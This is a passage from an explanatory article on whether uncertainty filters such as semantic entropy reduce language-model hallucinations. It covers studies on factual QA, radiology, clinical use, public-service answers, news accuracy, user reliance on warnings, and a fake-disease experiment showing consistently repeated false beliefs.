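The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined a third of the questions. This is strong evidence that many errors on SimpleQA change from one run to the next, even in large models from 2025. Some of the remaining errors also vary between runs. A wrong answer that comes up 60% of the time will appear in both of two samples 36% of the time, and the judging model can make mistakes.

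The filter also withheld some right answers, which lowered plain accuracy for all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points. A company that competed on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter withheld 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so it is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

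Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. Even without the filter, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the filter, none of the four abstained enough to avoid a negative score at penalties of 3 and 9.

### Stating a threshold and imposing one

Smaller models barely respond to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, abstention fell by less than one percentage point when the threshold was raised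 from 0.5 to 0.9, when it should have risen. Moon therefore warns that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model follows the threshold.

Part of the problem seems to be how models use their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence stays about the same as penalties rise, and still ranks right answers above wrong ones about as well as before. Models could use this information to make better decisions, but they don't. Without instructions, a model applies its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold suits a setting in which a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.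 That may be reasonable for a quiz but not for a question about drug doses.

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model's decision. Moon did this with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Raw P(True) poorly predicts how often answers are right, so he first recalibrated it on questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a raw value of 0.95 were right only 60% of the time, the software would treat 0.95 as 0.6. The software then released an answer only if its recalibrated value exceeded the threshold.

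| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

The threshold now works as intended, but few answers were safe enough to release. When the models had to answer every question, they were right on only 35% to 61% of a larger set that included these. At a threshold of 0.9, the system did barely better than one that never answered. The method also needs labelled examples. With one of the models and a threshold of 0.75, recalibrating on 100 labelled questions gave worse results than never answering, while 200 were enough for a small gain.

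### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods choose the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. They require a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. In one common version, the developer decides what share α of questions may at most receive a wrong answer, and then picks the most lenient threshold for which

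(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the probability that the system gives it a wrong answer is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions. This holds however bad the model and the uncertainty score are. With a useless score, the system meets the limit by withholding nearly everything.

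Suppose the 1,000 invented answers are the calibration set. The filter released 135 wrong answers, and (135 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 13.6%, so this threshold would satisfy a limit of 14% but not one of 10%. The limit applies to all questions, including those that get no answer. Among the answers users see, 17.6% are wrong, and bounding that rate requires a different calculation.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate, not to any particular answer. If half the questions are about adults and half are about children, a 14% limit allows wrong answers to 4% of the questions about adults and 24% of those about children, so the limit would understate the risk for someone asking about a child. Consistent errors count towards the limit if the calibration set includes them and someone has marked them wrong. But the score can't distinguish them from right answers, so a strict limit may force the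 system to withhold many right answers too.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Moon's recalibrated threshold is not a conformal method, but it also depends on this resemblance, and he tested what happens without it. He recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below one that always abstained. When he recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still useful. A developer who calibrates on easy questions risks releasing too many errors on hard ones and can't detect the problem from the scores alone.

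### Who gets the remaining errors

An overall gain in accuracy can be very unevenly distributed across groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. When the classifiers withheld their least confident predictions, average accuracy rose on every dataset, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than others or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence entails another, halving coverage (the share of predictions not withheld) raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell.

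The cause is a misleading shortcut. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier trained on X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It will then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet. If the classifier makes these mistakes with high confidence, a filter that withholds uncertain predictions won't remove them. The filter may also withhold some correct predictions for these patients, which tend to have lower confidence.

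Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an artificial reference that released the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, so the filter benefited that group less than one that ignored groups would have.

These were not generative language models, and a filter based on semantic entropy might behave differently, but consistent errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the 1,000 invented questions are about common diseases and half are about rare ones, and all 100 consistent errors concern the rare diseases. The filter withholds the same proportion of each kind of answer as before.

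| | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, confabulations, consistent errors | 400, 100, 0 | 300, 100, 100 |
| Accuracy without the filter | 80% | 60% |
| Right answers, confabulations, consistent errors after filtering | 360, 20, 0 | 270, 20, 95 |
| Coverage | 76% | 77% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 70% |

Coverage is almost identical for common and rare diseases, so comparing who gets answers would not reveal a problem. But withholding uncertain answers reduces errors by 80% for common diseases and by only 42.5% for rare ones, and the accuracy gap widens from 20 to about 25 percentage points. A patient with a rare disease who hears that the system is right 82% of the time will trust it too much.

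Setting a stricter threshold for rare diseases would not close this gap, because consistent errors on these diseases have low uncertainty scores. Jones and colleagues had more success training the classifier to reach similar accuracy in every group before any filtering. The filter then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

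## Whether filtering helps in medicine, public information and everyday use

The number of medical images is growing faster than the number of radiologists, so hospitals are interested in language models that accept images. These models make many mistakes. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discrete semantic entropy, which is calculated only from counts of answers, can identify the questions a model should leave to someone else.

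### A filter for radiology questions

The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models, on 706 questions about medical images. Five hundred came from VQA-Med 2019, a public benchmark whose questions are split equally among the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ shown and the abnormality. The other 206 questions used images from routine examinations, and the correct answer was the diagnosis that four radiologists had agreed on.

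Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1, then grouped its own answers by meaning. One more answer, at temperature 0.1, served as the model's actual reply. A medical student marked the replies and passed uncertain cases to two senior radiologists.

Wienholt and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, which correspond to 1.38 and 0.69 nats. The sotorasib question, at 0.90 nats, would pass the first and fail the second. Even the stricter threshold is fairly lenient, because if nine of the 15 samples mean one thing and six mean another, the entropy is 0.29 in base 10 and the system still answers. Some of the errors that got through may therefore have been confabulations that a lower threshold would have stopped.

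| Model | Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on these | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 (100%) | 51.7% | 341 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 65.9% | 170 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 76.3% | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 (100%) | 54.8% | 319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 60.4% | 248 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 68.3% | 158 |

(The paper prints 62.9% instead of 65.9% and 63.8% instead of 68.3%, but its own counts and stated gains give the figures in the table.)

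At the stricter threshold, the filter removed 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. For GPT-4.1, it removed 50% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. The same threshold removes fewer of GPT-4.1's answers because they vary less. When both models answered 499 questions, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model and each clinical use.

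Much of the gain on VQA-Med came from refusing questions about abnormalities. Both models named the scan type, plane or organ correctly 70% to 83% of the time, but identified the abnormality only 13% or 14% of the time. At the stricter threshold, GPT-4o answered 11 of the 125 abnormality questions. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the change in the mix of questions would have raised its overall accuracy from 59% to about 73%, but it actually rose to 79%. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives a rise from 63% to 74%, compared with an actual rise to 76%.

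A developer could get a similar benefit without any sampling by not letting the models answer questions about abnormalities. With GPT-4.1, that rule would leave 375 questions, of which the model got 80% right. The entropy filter left 373, with 76% right. Unlike the filter, the rule only works if the developer already knows where the model is weak. But whoever tests a filter should still compare it with a simple rule like this, because otherwise a rise in accuracy can be mistaken for a better ability to spot individual errors.

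The filter did little good on questions about the abnormality, which is usually what a patient cares about most. After filtering, GPT-4.1 still answered 31 of these 125 questions and got 28 wrong. Its accuracy was 10%, compared with 13% when it answered all 125. With so few answers, the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. GPT-4o still answered 11 and got 4 right.

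The results for the 206 diagnoses were only slightly better. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, but it answered only 29 questions, and the gain was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34% to 45%, and it answered 126. More than half of the diagnoses that passed the stricter filter were wrong. At 45% accuracy, releasing an answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong diagnosis is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one, which seems unlikely in a hospital.

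In one published example, GPT-4o described a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" in all 15 samples, so the entropy was zero even though the answer was wrong. Wienholt and colleagues call such errors a significant residual risk and say that a radiologist should verify any answer before anyone acts on it in safety-critical work.

The procedure costs an estimated $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, of which $0.11 pays for the 15 answers and $0.61 for comparing them. The same expensive model compared the answers, checking every pair in both directions, for a total of 210 checks. Because the calls can run in parallel, the procedure takes about six seconds, twice as long as a single call.

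This was a retrospective study of existing images, and no radiologist worked with the filtered answers. The diagnosis set was also easier than real practice because somebody had already picked out the most informative image from the many in each CT or MRI scan. Wienholt and colleagues therefore describe their results as a best case and ask for prospective studies that follow doctors and patients.

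Both models are old by 2026 standards. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* compared seven models without a filter and found limited accuracy and frequent hallucinations in all of them, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones with this weakness. More recent models may well read images better. If their remaining errors are also more consistent, as GPT-4.1's were compared with GPT-4o's, the filter would help less.

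### Other clinical evidence

Uncertainty scores can also help when a model classifies medical text, such as case reports. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods. One method based on consistency had relatively good *calibration* on two of three benchmarks, meaning that its confidence was close to how often it was right. But it was little better than guessing at separating its errors from its correct answers, with an AUROC of only 0.584.

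The two results are compatible. Suppose a model answers correctly for 60% of the texts it is given and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to filter out wrong answers because they are all the same. A hospital considering a product described as "well calibrated" still has to ask how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

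In other clinical tasks, a filter would miss a large share of the errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors, while 42% contained hallucinations, such as a follow-up appointment that nobody had arranged, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Scoring a summary claim by claim might expose some of the invented appointments, but it can't flag a heart murmur that the summary never mentions, because there is no claim to score.

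Even a fully accurate answer doesn't guarantee a better decision. Artsi and colleagues also report a randomised trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues. Doctors who could use a language model were no faster than those who couldn't, and their diagnoses weren't significantly better, although the model alone reached 90% accuracy.

Bean and colleagues ran a larger experiment with members of the public, which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, include in their review of how people respond to AI errors. Given ten written medical scenarios, the 1,298 participants had to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do next, such as whether to seek urgent care. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone. People using these models did so in fewer than 34.5%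 of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever resources they normally would.

An uncertainty filter would have had little to remove here. Given the full scenarios, the models failed to name a relevant condition only about 5% of the time, so most of the loss must have arisen in the conversation. For example, a participant may have left out a symptom or misread a correct reply. The models were weaker on the next step, which they got right 56.3% of the time when tested alone, and a filter could have made more difference there.

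| Study | Design | Used an uncertainty filter? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienholt and colleagues | Retrospective, existing images | Yes | Accuracy of the model's answers |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* | Existing benchmarks | Yes | Accuracy of the model's labels |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries of 100 emergency visits | No | Errors in the text |
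| Goh and colleagues | Randomised, 50 doctors | No | Doctors' diagnoses and time |
| Bean and colleagues | Randomised, 1,298 members of the public | No | People's decisions in written scenarios |

None of these studies measured harm to patients. Two tested a filter and the other two involved users, but none studied people using filtered answers. No published trial appears to have compared outcomes between people given filtered answers and people given unfiltered ones. The claim that filtering makes medical use safer therefore depends on inferring better outcomes from more accurate answers, and the trials by Goh and Bean give good reason to doubt that outcomes follow accuracy closely.

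### Public services and news without a filter

Most people who ask a chatbot about their taxes or their rights get an answer that no uncertainty filter has screened. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers. Its lead author works at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London.

Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. A language model then wrote questions that each page could answer, along with the expected answers. It styled the questions as internet forum posts by invented people of different ages, incomes and regions. The resulting 22,066 question-and-answer pairs covered benefits, childcare, immigration and other matters. The researchers used them to compare 11 models on accuracy, answer length and how often they abstained.

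The models seldom abstained, and their long replies varied widely in quality. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Output from an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died. People who believed these answers might pay for a needless court case or never claim the benefit.

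Each question came from a page that answers it, so a model that never abstained could in principle have been right every time. The low rate of abstention is a problem only because the models also answered when they were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark, however, because a language model wrote both the questions and the expected answers, and three people checked a sample of only 100 pairs.

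It is hard to tell how much a filter would help with these questions, because we can know that an answer is wrong without knowing whether it would change if somebody asked again. The long replies would also need claim-by-claim scoring, which takes a lot of computation. For most questions of this kind, having the system look up the gov.uk page would take less.

A high abstention rate is poor evidence that few errors reach users. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more questions than Gemini 3 Pro when neither had a filter. Both still answered about the same share wrongly, because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Computer Weekly reports that the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that leading models had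 improved at recalling facts but still gave confident wrong answers "at significant rates".

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first results, published in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed matters such as asylum support. Staff marked the answers by hand. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and some applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

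The charity tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report on the study, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. On some days, several of them correctly answered that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they answered 2022.

The answer may have changed when somebody asked again because of a different random seed, as in confabulation, but there are other possible causes. The chatbot may have searched the web on Monday and not on Sunday, or found a different page, or the company may have updated the model overnight. If the cause is an old web page, ten samples drawn on Sunday from the same page could all give 2022, and the entropy would be zero. To find out whether a filter would have caught the error, the testers would have to ask several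 times on the same day with the same search results.

Other errors in the study are even less likely to be arbitrary. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked how much asylum seekers receive, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. A model that relies on old text may repeat the old name or rate in every sample.

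Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and gave 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. Most of the other answers gave correct figures. The error could be arbitrary, if Gemini seldom uses this method, or consistent, if it always uses it when it finds those two numbers.

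The American company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Almost 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The company used its own AI model to mark the answers, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. According to Forum AI, the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors. If that is right, readers who check only the answers that look unpolished will miss the ones most likely to be wrong.

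An uncertainty flag could in principle direct readers' attention better, because it doesn't depend on how an answer sounds. Whether it does depends on how people respond to it.

### What people do with a warning

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three responses to an AI answer. *Scepticism* is recognising that the answer may be wrong or need checking. *Verification* is checking it against another source, which may not reveal an error. *Reliance* means the answer affects the person's decision. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it because checking takes too long, or reject a wrong answer without checking it.

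All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails to change people's decisions, we seldom know why. They may not have believed the warning, or they may have checked the output and missed the error.

A general notice that the system can make mistakes is the easiest intervention, but it seems to do very little. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source reduced their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

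A simple explanation for these results, which the experiments don't prove, is that a notice under every answer gives readers no information about any particular answer. They can only trust every answer a little less or ignore the notice, and people with work to finish will tend to ignore it.

A filter's flag is more specific because it marks only some answers. In the closest experiment in the review, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people problems from a law-school entrance test and asked them to estimate numbers from images, with advice from a model. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw highlighting on the words the model was uncertain about, and a third saw advice that implied the answer without giving it. Each of these changes reduced *over-reliance*, the acceptance of wrong advice, in at least some versions of the experiment. But they generally did not improve *appropriate reliance*,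 which also requires accepting correct advice.

Suppose people follow 80 of 100 correct pieces of advice and 80 of 100 incorrect ones, and after a warning they follow 60 of each. Over-reliance has fallen by a quarter, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The warning has worked like a filter that removes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate because its uncertainty score can't distinguish them. In some of Bo's conditions, participants became more confident after a poor decision.

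More informative warnings have worked better. When Cabrera and colleagues told users where a system tended to fail, the users got better at detecting its errors in three domains. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. People's confidence in the answers then came closer to the model's accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

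A developer could turn a semantic entropy score into phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this is a guess", but the phrases can't be more informative than the score. If a model consistently repeats the same wrong answer, the score would be low and the system would express high confidence. In a product based on GPT-4.1, for example, the 28 wrong abnormality answers that passed the filter would have appeared with reassuring words.

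Another approach is to help people check answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or visibly inconsistent explanations. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may just make it feel complete.

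Courts have seen many cases in which people were warned but did not check. One public database listed 1,434 legal cases with AI hallucinations by May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Scientific American describes a lawyer sanctioned by the Alabama Supreme Court who, after learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. We can't tell from these cases how common such behaviour is, because the database leaves out lawyers who check their citations. But they show that some professionals fail to check even when they know about a specific error and their career is at risk.

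Invented citations should be relatively easy for a filter to catch, since a model that makes up a case name will often make up a different one the next time. Looking the case up in a legal database is more reliable, and it also works when the model invents the same name every time.

Much less is known about outright refusals. None of the 18 studies measured what people do after a system declines to answer. The designer hopes they will look the matter up, but they might instead rephrase the question until the system answers, or ask another chatbot that has no filter. If refusals are frequent, they might also stop using the system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore accurate advice or avoid a system. A radiologist whose system declines more than half of all questions, as GPT-4o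 did at the stricter threshold, could well give up on it.

### False reassurance

Users who know that a filter withholds doubtful answers may assume that the remaining answers have been checked, and so check less themselves. This would offset some of the benefit of having fewer errors.

The example of 1,000 hypothetical answers shows how large this effect could be. Without a filter, 300 errors reach users. If users check half of all answers, right or wrong, and a check always finds the error, they act on 150 errors. With the filter, only 135 errors reach them. The last column uses the earlier illustrative weights of one unit of harm for a confabulation and ten for a consistent error, and assumes that users check both kinds equally often.

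| | Errors that reach users | Share of answers checked | Errors acted on | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 300 | 50% | 150 | 600 |
| Filter, same amount of checking | 135 | 50% | 68 | 495 |
| Filter, much less checking | 135 | 10% | 122 | 891 |

If users keep checking half of the answers, the filter cuts the number of errors they act on by 55%. If they check only a tenth, the reduction is 19%. Even if they stop checking entirely, they act on fewer errors in this example than they did without the filter, 135 instead of 150.

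This does not hold for more careful users. If they check 80% of unfiltered answers, they act on 60 errors. With the filter, they would act on more than 60 if they checked less than about 56% of answers. The risk of false reassurance from a filter is therefore greatest for people who were careful before, such as conscientious doctors and lawyers.

Harm can also rise while the number of errors falls. With these weights, it rises from 600 to 891 units when users check only a tenth of the answers, and the filter is worse than no filter whenever they check less than about 39%. If all errors are weighted equally, the filter no longer increases harm for users who started out checking 50% of the answers.

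Nobody seems to have measured how much less people check outputs when a filter is in place, so the drop to a tenth is an assumption. Several findings make some drop likely. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), earlier research found that people seek advice more when they are confident in its quality, though it is unclear how far this explains reliance on generative AI. The US government's health research agency, AHRQ, warns that clinicians may review AI output less carefully because hospitals introduce these tools to save them effort. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues note that users may treat a tool's answers as checked if a company promotes it as reliable or already vetted.

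Users may also have good reason to check less. Without the filter, 30% of the invented answers are wrong, so users find an error in roughly one check in three. With the filter, 17.6% are wrong, and the rate falls to fewer than one in five. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the hours the tool was meant to save. A user who compares the effort with the number of errors found will sensibly check less, without knowing that most of the remaining errors are consistent and may do more harm.

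The assumption that a check always finds the error is also too optimistic. Many people check a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot again. This exposes confabulations, but the filter has already removed most of those, and 95 of the 135 remaining errors are consistent ones that the chatbot repeats. Even if every user checked every answer this way, they would still act on at least 95 errors, and some would trust the answer more after checking it. Opening a source or asking a colleague doesn't have this weakness.

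Wienholt and colleagues say that only prospective studies with users can settle some questions, including whether users rely too much on the released answers. Such a study could randomly give some radiologists filtered answers and others unfiltered ones, and record how often each group opens the original images, how often it finds the errors, and what it finally reports. Measuring only the accuracy of the answers would not reveal a loss of vigilance, because the released answers would look better whether or not radiologists became less vigilant.

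## False beliefs that the model repeats every time

A filter that blocks answers with high semantic entropy will release a false answer if the model gives it every time. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat which European country has fado as its national music, and it consistently answered Portugal, which is correct. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, asked Llama 3 8B to name the world's first teletext service, and it answered Oracle, when the first was Ceefax. They had restricted that question set to answers the model gives consistently. If all ten sampled answers are "Oracle", the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when all ten are "Portugal".

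### Why agreement can't reveal these errors

A score based on agreement depends only on the number of samples with each meaning, so it is some function f(n₁, n₂, …) of those counts. Replacing entropy with a cleverer formula doesn't help, because ten samples that agree will always score f(10), whether the answer is Portugal or Oracle.

The argument also applies to answers that vary a little. Suppose the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another each have a probability of 0.9, and in both cases one alternative has the remaining 0.1. The group sizes then follow the same distribution for both questions, so the score is equally likely to rank either answer as more suspect, and the AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. Drawing more samples would only estimate that same distribution more precisely.

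A model may assign slightly different probabilities to true answers and to the false ones it repeats. If a true answer has a probability of 0.999 and a false one 0.97, ten samples will all agree 99% of the time for the true answer and 74% for the false one. With a hundred samples, the figures are 90% and 5%. A hundred samples would therefore reveal some errors that look consistent in ten, but would take ten times the computation. Comparing samples fails completely only when the model gives the false answer as high a probability as it gives to facts.

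To catch these errors, a detector needs information beyond whether the model's answers agree. It can get this from the model's activations, a second model or external evidence.

### How a false answer becomes the likeliest one

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards those of its training text. Suppose nine in ten pages that answer a certain question repeat the same misconception, and the rest give the right answer. A model that matched this text would give the false answer with probability 0.9. If the answer is a single token with one alternative, ten samples at temperature 1 would all be wrong in the same way 35% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the false answer rises to 0.988, and all ten samples would be wrong 88% of the time.

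Outdated facts can have the same effect. A benefit rate that stood for years may appear on thousands of pages, while its replacement appears on only a few. If the rate changed after the training text was collected, the text won't include the new rate at all. The old asylum-support rate that Gemini and Claude sometimes gave in Full Fact's test may be an example.

Repetition also makes a claim look better supported than it is. If nine websites copy a mistake from a tenth, the model's training text contains the mistake ten times, although only one person made it.

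These explanations are plausible, but researchers have seldom traced a particular consistent error to its source. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause such errors, and they call for controlled experiments. One way to run such an experiment is to publish an invented falsehood and see whether it appears in chatbots' answers.

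### Bixonimania

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two posts about it on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed.

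The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), lists only fictional authors. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), claims in its full title to use an "r-BS design". The team left many such clues. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the papers thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper states that it is made up.

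In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some prompts named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids.

Osmanovic Thunström's main explanation is that the models learned about the disease in training. She points to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages used as training text. But she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, and the dates suggest that at least one did so here. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026) dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024. The preprint server received the first paper two days later and published it on 26 April, so the reply can't have come from either paper. The project had started only in March, and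 developers usually need longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it, so Copilot more likely found one of the blog posts through a web search.

A third possibility is that the model had no information about bixonimania and answered as if the disease named in the question were real. That can't easily explain every reply. According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, one AI tool reported that the disease affects one person in 90,000. The abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* gives the same invented figure. A model making up a number would be very unlikely to produce this one, so the planted text must have reached it through training or a search.

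To separate the two routes, someone would have to switch off web search and ask two versions of a model the same questions, one version trained on text from before March 2024 and the other on later text. If only the later version described the disease correctly, that version must have learned about the disease in training. The published accounts of the experiment describe no such test. They also don't report how often the same prompt produced the same answer, so we can't tell whether the models repeated these errors every time.

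The chatbots' false belief in bixonimania doesn't seem to have been firmly established. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. An agreement score for the first reply would therefore have given no information about bixonimania. If a question had named the disease, ten samples based on the same blog post could easily have agreed with one another.

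An error like the fake disease can also spread to new sources. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look more credible to the models. The style of the fake papers may also have contributed. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School says in Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing.

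In 2026, Straight Arrow News found that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT no longer suggested bixonimania for sore eyes or dark circles, and that they said it wasn't real when asked directly. Google said the earlier replies came from older models, according to Qazinform. But by then *Nature* had published an article exposing the hoax, and a chatbot with web search could have found the article. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that newer models are better at recognising a fake paper before anyone has exposed it.

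### How common consistent errors are

Tan and colleagues studied consistent errors on ordinary benchmark questions without web search. For each question, they took the model's *greedy* answer, produced by always choosing the most likely token, and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if it had the same meaning as all 15 samples.

This definition is strict because an error that recurs in 14 of the 15 samples counts as varying. It is also lenient, because a temperature of 0.5 makes answers agree more often than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used. In the example of the misconception with a probability of 0.9, all 15 samples would agree 83% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 21% of the time at temperature 1. The number of errors counted as consistent therefore depends partly on the settings.

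Tan and colleagues counted consistent and varying errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. As the models got larger, the number of varying errors fell markedly, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

If this pattern holds more widely, filters will become less useful as models improve. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model made 200 confabulations and 100 consistent errors. If a larger model made 50 confabulations and still made 100 consistent errors, accuracy would be 85% instead of 70%. But a filter that caught every confabulation would remove only one third of the larger model's errors, compared with two thirds of the smaller model's.

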